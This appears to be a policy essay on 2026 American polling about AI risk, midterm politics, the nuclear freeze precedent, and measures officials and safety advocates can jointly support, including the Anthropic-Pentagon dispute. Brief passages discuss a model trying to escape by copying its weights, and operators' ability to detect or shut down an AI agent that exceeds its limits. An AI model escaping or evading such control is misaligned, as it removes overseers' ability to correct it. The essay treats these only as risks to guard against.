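In September 2026, days after Amodei called for slower AI development, Politico published a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought this outcome was almost certain. "Moderate risk" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another, so we can't infer from the 63% how probable respondents thought it was.

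The share of people alarmed about AI depends heavily on the question asked. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Politico's figure is more than twice as high, but it includes people who saw only a moderate risk, and its poll followed a summer of incidents. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

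Polls conflict even on simple questions, such as whether voters view AI favourably. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March found that 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). A July HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters found 56% favourable and 36% unfavourable, according to *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026). Far more of NBC's respondents took neither side, which explains part of the gap. But among those who took a side, 36% were favourable in NBC's poll and 61% in HarrisX's.

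Poll results are more consistent on what the government should do. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards.

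The most relevant result for security officials comes from another September poll, cited by Hashim and colleagues, in which 60% of respondents wanted the United States to slow AI development for the sake of safety, "even if that means China gets ahead of us". The Pentagon rejects that trade-off. But the question's wording implies that slowing down would make AI safe, and it doesn't describe what China might do with its lead. A Pentagon official could reasonably expect less support for slowing down if the question mentioned Chinese weapons.

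The public and the officials may both see misuse as the main danger from AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's poll that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The Institute for Security and Technology's respondents also ranked misuse first.

### Few voters put AI first

In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. About 2% of voters thought extinction was likely and named AI, while a quarter thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

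If a quarter of that 2% switched parties over AI, a candidate's margin would change by one percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That might worry a senator in a very close race, but not many others. AI had not risen far among voters' priorities by September, when the pollster David Shor ranked it 22nd, about level with crime.

Party loyalty weakens the pressure further. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. Yet 40% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and only 18% disapproved. Some saw no conflict, since 28% of Republicans thought Trump put safety first too. Others may have disagreed with him but not cared enough to say they disapproved.

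Politicians can also be wrong about what voters think. Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed thousands of candidates for state legislatures and found that candidates from both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. One likely reason is that conservative voters contacted politicians more often. On foreign policy, Kull and Destler argued in *Misreading the Public* (1999) that officials after the Cold War wrongly believed Americans wanted to withdraw from the world.

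Officials who ask for the public's views on AI often hear from very few people. When the Commerce Department asked for comments on AI models that anyone can download, it received 326, or about one for every million Americans. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared this consultation with similar ones in Australia and Colombia and found little sign that officials in any of the three countries had responded to what they heard.

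Secrecy makes it harder for voters to hold officials accountable for security policy than for most other policy. Voters could demand that the government test powerful models for hacking ability, and the NSA already has orders to do so. But the test is classified, so voters can't learn the results or punish anyone for ignoring them.

### The November midterms

Findings from the midterm elections seemed to conflict on whether AI influenced votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the exit polls as proof that the issue had mattered.

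CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters on the single most important issue facing the country. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for everything else. Both findings can be true, because someone who chooses the economy from a list of issues can also call data centres a major factor, especially if they blame data centres for a higher electricity bill.

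Voters showed their opposition to data centres most clearly when they could decide directly, and the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Newsweek that Democratic and Republican areas had voted much the same way. Politicians noticed this opposition. Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" in September, but a political fund he financed was attacking a Democrat in Colorado for supporting data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

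The voters complained mostly about electricity, water and the local environment, though Persily thought broader anxiety about AI played a part. A town can refuse a data centre's building permit but has no say in how the Air Force tests AI. Opposition to data centres could slow AI development as a side effect without making any model safer.

The congressional races provide weaker evidence. Leading the Future, the fund that opposes AI regulation, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Two groups hostile to the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, claimed eleven defeats among the candidates they targeted, but that total counts the Ohio Republican Jon Husted twice. Gage warns that most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

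Public First, a network that Anthropic helped fund, supported AI safety candidates in both parties, so its results offer a rough way to separate the effect of a candidate's party from the effect of their position on AI. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, also lost, after saying in September that "we must slow down development". Party seems to have had the larger effect.

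Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. But they had not agreed on instructions for the security agencies. Basu describes September proposals ranging from a select committee with subpoena power to a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years. He expected deadlock until early 2029 whichever party won, because Trump could veto any bill.

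### Congress follows the public, up to a point

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether public discussion of AI affects what members of Congress say about it. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles.

He then made a keyword list for each of three ways of framing AI: innovation (growth and industry), ethics (such as bias, transparency and safety) and competition, mainly with China. A message counted towards a frame if it contained at least one word from that frame's list, so one message could count towards all three.

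In his first model, he compared the public's messages with Congress's in the same week. He accounted for how each week's total depends on earlier weeks, since otherwise two rising trends could look related by chance. The results below show how Congress's messages changed when the public's rose by one standard deviation, a typical weekly fluctuation.

| Frame | Congress's weekly average | Extra messages | Increase | p-value |
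|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the overall and innovation results are below that level. Congress had very little effect on the public, about 2%. A second model included the public, Congress and the newspaper together and estimated effects over the following weeks. The pattern was the same, and public attention accounted for about 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

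Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI in general, but appears to influence how Congress frames the subject only on economic questions. The difference between the economic and ethics estimates could easily be due to chance. It is 0.20 messages, and the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.26 if we treat the two estimates as independent. Even for competition, the data can't rule out an increase of about a quarter.

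People who use #AI on Twitter are also an unrepresentative sample of the public. Only 5% of their messages mentioned ethics, compared with 28% of Congress's. Some outside event could have prompted both groups to talk about AI in the same week, and Schiff cautions against treating the link between them as proof that one influenced the other. Few people were discussing extinction from AI when the data end, three years before ChatGPT's release.

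If the pattern still holds, a public campaign about extinction could lead members of Congress to talk more about AI, but about jobs or China instead of extinction. In Schiff's data, the share of Congress's AI messages about competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter, with no detectable public influence.

Ethics rose even faster, to about half, and again the public did not lead. Somebody else must have put it on the agenda, perhaps experts and advocacy groups. That fits the 2021 experiment in which ethical emails to state legislators did as well as economic ones. Advocates with an ethical argument may do better taking it directly to legislators than hoping voters will pass it on.

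### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign is the strongest precedent for mass pressure on security policy. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York. That November, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but in October the Senate rejected the idea.

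President Reagan opposed the freeze and said foreign agents had helped instigate the movement, much as Trump later blamed "negative forces" for warnings about AI. But Reagan opened talks with the Soviet Union on reducing long-range weapons in June 1982, when the movement was near its peak.

In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf used statistics and case studies to test whether protest had affected American decisions to seek arms talks from Eisenhower's presidency to Reagan's. He concluded that it had, and that the nuclear freeze movement helped bring Reagan's administration into talks. Protesters can make leaders fear losing votes, strengthen sympathetic members of Congress, and supply ideas to officials who already want a change.

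Congress's control of funding for new missiles gave it particularly useful leverage. In 1983 several moderate Democrats, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, supported the MX missile in return for a more flexible American position in the arms talks. They used the public mood to bargain more than they supported a freeze themselves. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser that year, later told the historian Lawrence Wittner that the White House had seen the freeze movement as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and possibly to Reagan's re-election.

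The main objection is that Reagan had his own reasons to negotiate. He hated nuclear weapons, and had argued before becoming president that treaties should cut arsenals instead of just limiting their growth. European allies also wanted talks. In 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. His biggest arms agreement came in 1987, after the freeze movement had faded and Gorbachev had taken power. The movement probably affected when the talks began and how flexible the American position was. The case that it led to the 1987 treaty is much weaker, and neither country ever froze its arsenal.

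AI advocates have less to bargain with than nuclear freeze campaigners did. Congress paid for every nuclear missile, so it could threaten to withhold the money, but private investors fund most frontier AI. Local votes on data centres give the public some power over the companies' construction plans, but they don't offer Washington anything to trade. Freeze campaigners could also ask voters to approve a single proposal, while AI advocates disagree about whether to seek testing, a coordinated slowdown or a ban.

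### From briefings to YouTube

For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that some of the groups they supported have since turned to mass audiences. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced video creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society.

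ControlAI's figures show that paying established creators can get far more views than posting on its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and a SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, reached 5.8 million.

View counts don't show whether a video persuaded anyone, and many of the viewers don't vote in American elections. Hank Green, who made and presented the SciShow episode, may not be convinced himself, since he said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The Seismic Foundation, which markets AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI.

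*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers, treats public pressure and policymakers' own beliefs as mostly separate routes to change and argues that the second is badly neglected. By its count, 40 members of Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026, and only about three were making some personal sacrifice to push for safety.

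The essay also cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. A video probably does less per viewer but reaches thousands of times more people, so which is more useful depends on whether advocates need to change many voters' views slightly or a few officials' views a lot.

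### Does publicity polarise?

Some people who work on AI policy fear that mass campaigning will turn AI risk into a partisan cause and make officials in a Republican administration harder to persuade. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that funding for opposing camps had polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resist it. The think tank head replies that AI policy is already partisan, so advocates have little left to protect.

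The polls support neither view completely. In April, Fox News (2026) found voters almost evenly split over which party would handle AI better, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two polls don't measure a trend because their questions differ.

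*Trump and AI* found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety first. The gap was much wider when the question mentioned Trump: 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of his AI policy. Voters in both parties mostly want the same thing from AI policy but disagree about whether the president is providing it. A campaign that attacks Trump would probably lose Republicans who agree with it about safety.

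Publicity can also damage an advocate's standing with officials. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI danger, told creators in Berkeley that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then got 10 million views. He had found the murder detail in Anthropic's own paper, but an NSA analyst who saw the video before meeting an AI safety group might wonder whether the group also chose its claims for effect.

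## Policies that both sides can support for different reasons

An official who distrusts an advocate can still support the advocate's rule for separate reasons. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorised agreement*. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein 1994), he gives the example of protecting endangered species. Some people think we have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine. They can all support the same law without settling who is right.

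People can also agree on a principle and leave its meaning open. Sunstein points out that Congress has often managed to create regulatory agencies only by telling them to do what is "feasible" or "reasonable", which leaves the hard choices to people who weren't part of the agreement. He is more interested in agreement on particular results, as when people accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without sharing a theory of criminal punishment. When people get stuck on an abstraction, he writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), they move to something more specific. Officials and advocates could benefit from doing the same, because they easily agree that humans should stay in control of AI but not on what that rules out.

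In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, where some researchers worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others about much more capable future systems. They recommend that the two camps agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it when their underlying dispute won't end soon and some practical step is urgent. One of their examples is the regulation of military AI, on which people from both camps had already worked together for years.

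### A test for shared policies

Whittlestone insists that measures advocates present as serving another government goal must "genuinely" serve it, and she rejects promoting safety policies under false pretences. One of her examples is using AI to help develop vaccines, which could protect people against pathogens designed with AI and would also appeal to officials who mainly care about innovation.

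A stricter version of her condition makes a useful test: the policy must serve the official's aim even if the advocate's main fear is mistaken. Let *p* be the probability that the official gives to that fear. The official should support a measure if

*p* × (benefit if the fear is right) + (1 − *p*) × (benefit if it is mistaken) > cost.

Suppose a measure costs 10 units and is worth 60 if the fear about AI is right. If it is worth 12 even when the fear is wrong, the official should support it whatever the probability *p* that the fear is right, and the advocate doesn't have to win any argument about AI. If it is worth only 4 when the fear is wrong, the official should support it only if *p* is above about 11%.

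Some good policies would fail this test. For example, an official who is sure that AI will stay under control gains very little from a coordinated slowdown. But at least five measures seem to pass.

| Measure | What an official gains if AI stays under control | What an advocate gains if it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Commanders keep their authority, and a software fault can't start a war | AI systems can't fire the most destructive weapons |
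| Protection of model weights | China can't steal American models | Nobody can copy a dangerous model to a place where its developer can't switch it off |
| Government testing | Troops find out whether a system works before they depend on it | Officials may learn that a model is dangerous before it does harm |
| Export controls on advanced chips | China's armed forces get less computing power | Fewer developers race at the frontier |
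| The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | The Pentagon is better prepared for a sudden advance | Senior officers have to think about how they would control one |

### Nuclear launch

Human control of nuclear launch is the easiest policy for both sides to support. In a 2026 survey of practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 96% of respondents said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. In the survey's nuclear section, respondents' greatest fear was an accident rather than a deliberate act by an enemy.

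An official can hold these views without believing that AI will ever disobey. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes Jack Shanahan's warning that AI that combines data from many sources "may create false confidence" in leaders' picture of a crisis. AI might also become so good at tracking other countries' nuclear forces that those countries doubt they could retaliate, which would give them more reason to strike first even if the AI was working perfectly.

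In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act as a statement of policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further. Its draft of the next defence bill would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them.

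The June committee draft is evidence of what a Republican-led committee would accept, but Congress may enact something different. The House passed its own bill in July, and on December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed on.

The reasons for the launch ban also support limits that the committee left out, such as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. If false confidence is the danger, software that detects missiles or suggests targets is dangerous too. In their foreword to the survey, Shanahan and Reiner note that AI is spreading through the sensing, warning and decision-support parts of nuclear command, even though launch decisions remain off limits. A president could therefore make the final decision alone and still base it on an AI system's false alarm.

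The survey's respondents agreed less about banning uses of AI that armed forces might want. Of those surveyed, 70% would forbid AI to start military action that could escalate a conflict between states, 67% would forbid autonomous cyber operations, and 56% would forbid lethal force without human authorisation. A ban on AI in mass surveillance got the least support, at 52%. The launch ban is popular partly because the Pentagon would give up almost nothing by accepting it.

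### Locked servers, tests and a committee

*Model weights* are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it after the developer shuts off the original. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security. A company at the highest level could withstand the most capable state spies.

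Some defences against the theft of model weights also work against a model that tries to escape. Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, and the company lets only 20 gigabytes a day leave the machines that store them. Copying the whole model out then takes 100 days, whether a Chinese hacker or the model itself is doing it. An official can support the limit without an opinion on whether models will try to escape.

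In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI suppliers. A developer that doesn't sell to the Pentagon could ignore them. Securing a model's weights also doesn't prevent *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on an American model's answers to ordinary customers.

Both sides can also support testing. An officer wants to know that a weapon will hit the right target, while an advocate wants to know that people can stop it. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked security officials whether operators could detect and correct an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation and 26% thought it difficult or impossible.

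The Senate committee's June draft addresses both concerns. It would require autonomous weapons to have manual fail-safes, a way for operators to intervene or shut them down, and records of how they chose their targets. It would also require the Pentagon to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Advocates could have proposed much of this, but in the same draft senators urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

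Funding could be a problem, because the committee made the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work reliably, and the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The House's draft had no comparable requirements for human oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

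People can also support the same test without agreeing on what should happen if a system fails it. A programme manager may want a quick repair, while an advocate may want the developer to stop training more capable systems, so their agreement could end once the results arrive.

Supporting the AI Futures Steering Committee requires even less compromise from either side. Congress created it in the fiscal 2026 defence act, to be led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast progress towards artificial general intelligence, study what rivals are doing, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt and govern such systems. An official who fears a Chinese breakthrough needs those forecasts as much as an advocate worried about AI risk does.

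The committee's report is due by the end of January 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see the committee as part of a general push for faster adoption, and they ask whether the new AI committees will fix the Pentagon's old difficulty turning prototypes into working equipment or repeat it. For now, advocates have gained the attention of senior officers. The committee can recommend limits but can't hold back a system by itself.

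### The contract that Anthropic refused

The survey's smallest majorities were for limits on lethal autonomy and mass surveillance, the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The survey began after that dispute, so some respondents may have been taking sides in it.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses of its Claude models: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", and negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down the following month. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also said AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon's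 spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in either use.

If we take both sides at their word, they mostly agreed on the outcome but disagreed about who should decide. Officials thought they should interpret the law themselves and that no supplier should have a veto over a military operation. Anthropic did not trust existing law to keep up with what AI makes possible. This is nearly the reverse of Sunstein's examples, in which people accept a rule and argue about the reasons for it.

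On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a *supply-chain risk*. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on American systems. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted all lawful uses but said its contract still excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

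The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

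The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Many advocates want developers to have that ability so they can correct or shut down a model that misbehaves, but a commander in battle would see it as a way for a company to switch off the army's software. An incompletely theorised agreement can't help much here, because the two sides disagree about whether developers should have this ability.

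### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without AI, because other companies were willing to supply it. A supplier can block a use of AI only if every capable competitor also refuses.

It probably had more effect in Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill on military AI in March, Gillibrand introduced another in June, and House members from both parties wrote a third. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe all three as attempts to write Anthropic's restrictions into federal law. Gillibrand's bill has large exceptions, though. Responsible Statecraft reports that it would not restrict systems that are semi-autonomous, non-lethal, or classed as defensive.

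The Senate committee's draft addresses the same issues. It would ban AI from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and from monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) attributes the proposed ban to the dispute. Senator Mark Kelly also added a provision to keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

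The timing and content are consistent with Anthropic having had influence, though not every provision is. Members of both parties had already sought the nuclear launch ban in 2023, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from an existing Pentagon directive. The ban on domestic monitoring is the provision most likely to reflect Anthropic's influence, although the Arms Control Association finds it less specific than what other Democratic senators had proposed. Congress also received several other appeals for limits, including *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

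The Pentagon may find limits on its use of AI easier to accept from Congress than from a supplier, because a law applies to every company and gives none of them a veto. Advocates who want the same limits as Anthropic might therefore have more success lobbying the armed services committees than pushing for contract terms.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. Stix and Maas warn that such wording lets people appear to agree while remaining free to do different things. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome because it produces no clear action and discourages further debate. The Senate committee tried to make the phrase more concrete by requiring shutdown methods and records. Without such details, a programme manager under orders to hurry would decide what "appropriate" means.

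### When one side's reason disappears

Even a precise agreement lasts only while both sides still have their reasons for supporting it. Stix and Maas call these agreements potentially brittle, because people who have never examined their disagreement don't know when it will return.

Export controls on advanced chips are the clearest example. The Biden administration restricted sales to China in October 2022, shortly after Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Many AI safety advocates supported the controls because they thought that having fewer developers at the frontier would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

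Sullivan's reason became less influential under Trump. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and David Sacks argued that a ban would only push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, while sales would keep them dependent on American technology. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, but agreed that summer to let them resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share, and in January the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider such exports case by case. Congress also left Senator Banks's bill, which would have given American buyers priority, out of the fiscal 2026 defence act.

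None of this required anyone to change their mind about the danger of AI. In the invented example, the measure was worth 12 to the official even if the advocate's fear was mistaken. Suppose that value falls to 8 because the official now sees an advantage in selling chips. The measure's drawbacks still amount to 10, so the official will support it only if *p* is above about 4%. An official who thinks AI catastrophe is a hoax will not support it, so the advocate has to argue about AI risk again.

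It is hard to say how well the controls worked. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. Critics can say that the controls failed to preserve the American lead, and supporters can reply that China would have caught up sooner without them. An advocate might judge the controls less by the gap than by how many large training runs China can carry out, so people who support a policy for different reasons may also disagree about whether it is working.

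The controls were easy to loosen because they were regulations, which a president can change without Congress. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons looks more likely to last, particularly if it becomes law, since no company makes money by selling launch decisions. The advocates might be the ones to withdraw support for weight security, and many would do so if officials kept so much secret that independent researchers could no longer study frontier models.

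Stix and Maas also warn that a quick agreement can cut short a conversation that might have led to a better policy. An advocate who presents chip controls only as a way to beat China misses the chance to explain why the winner might also lose control of its AI. If the official later finds what looks like a better way to beat China, the advocate has given them no other reason to support the controls.

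### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the United States nor China would gain from a war that a machine started by mistake, so preventing accidents should be one of the easier things for them to agree on. Survey respondents would welcome an agreement. Of the diplomatic risks the survey listed, the lack of international norms for military AI worried them most, and more than a third called it extremely concerning.

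In late September 2026 the prospects for an agreement looked poor. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Gold (2026) found in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even Xi's position contrasted with Trump's. But in November Trump and Xi reached the agreement on military AI decisions that Bessent announced.

The agreement Bessent described covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but requires less. Biden and Xi said that humans should *control* the decision to use nuclear weapons, while in Bessent's account humans only have to be *involved*, and he did not say how much. An officer who has to approve 100 strikes in an eight-hour shift is involved in all of them but has less than five minutes for each. The agreement therefore does little to address speed, the respondents' top military worry.

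In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States and China don't seem to have promised anything that specific about AI. In September 2025 a group of AI safety organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which calls for a binding international agreement by the end of 2026. It has more than 300 signatories, but governments have only a few weeks left to meet the deadline.

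Both sides could probably support a duty to report AI accidents. Even a general who is certain that American AI will always obey would want China to tell the United States if a software fault caused a Chinese drone to attack an American ship.
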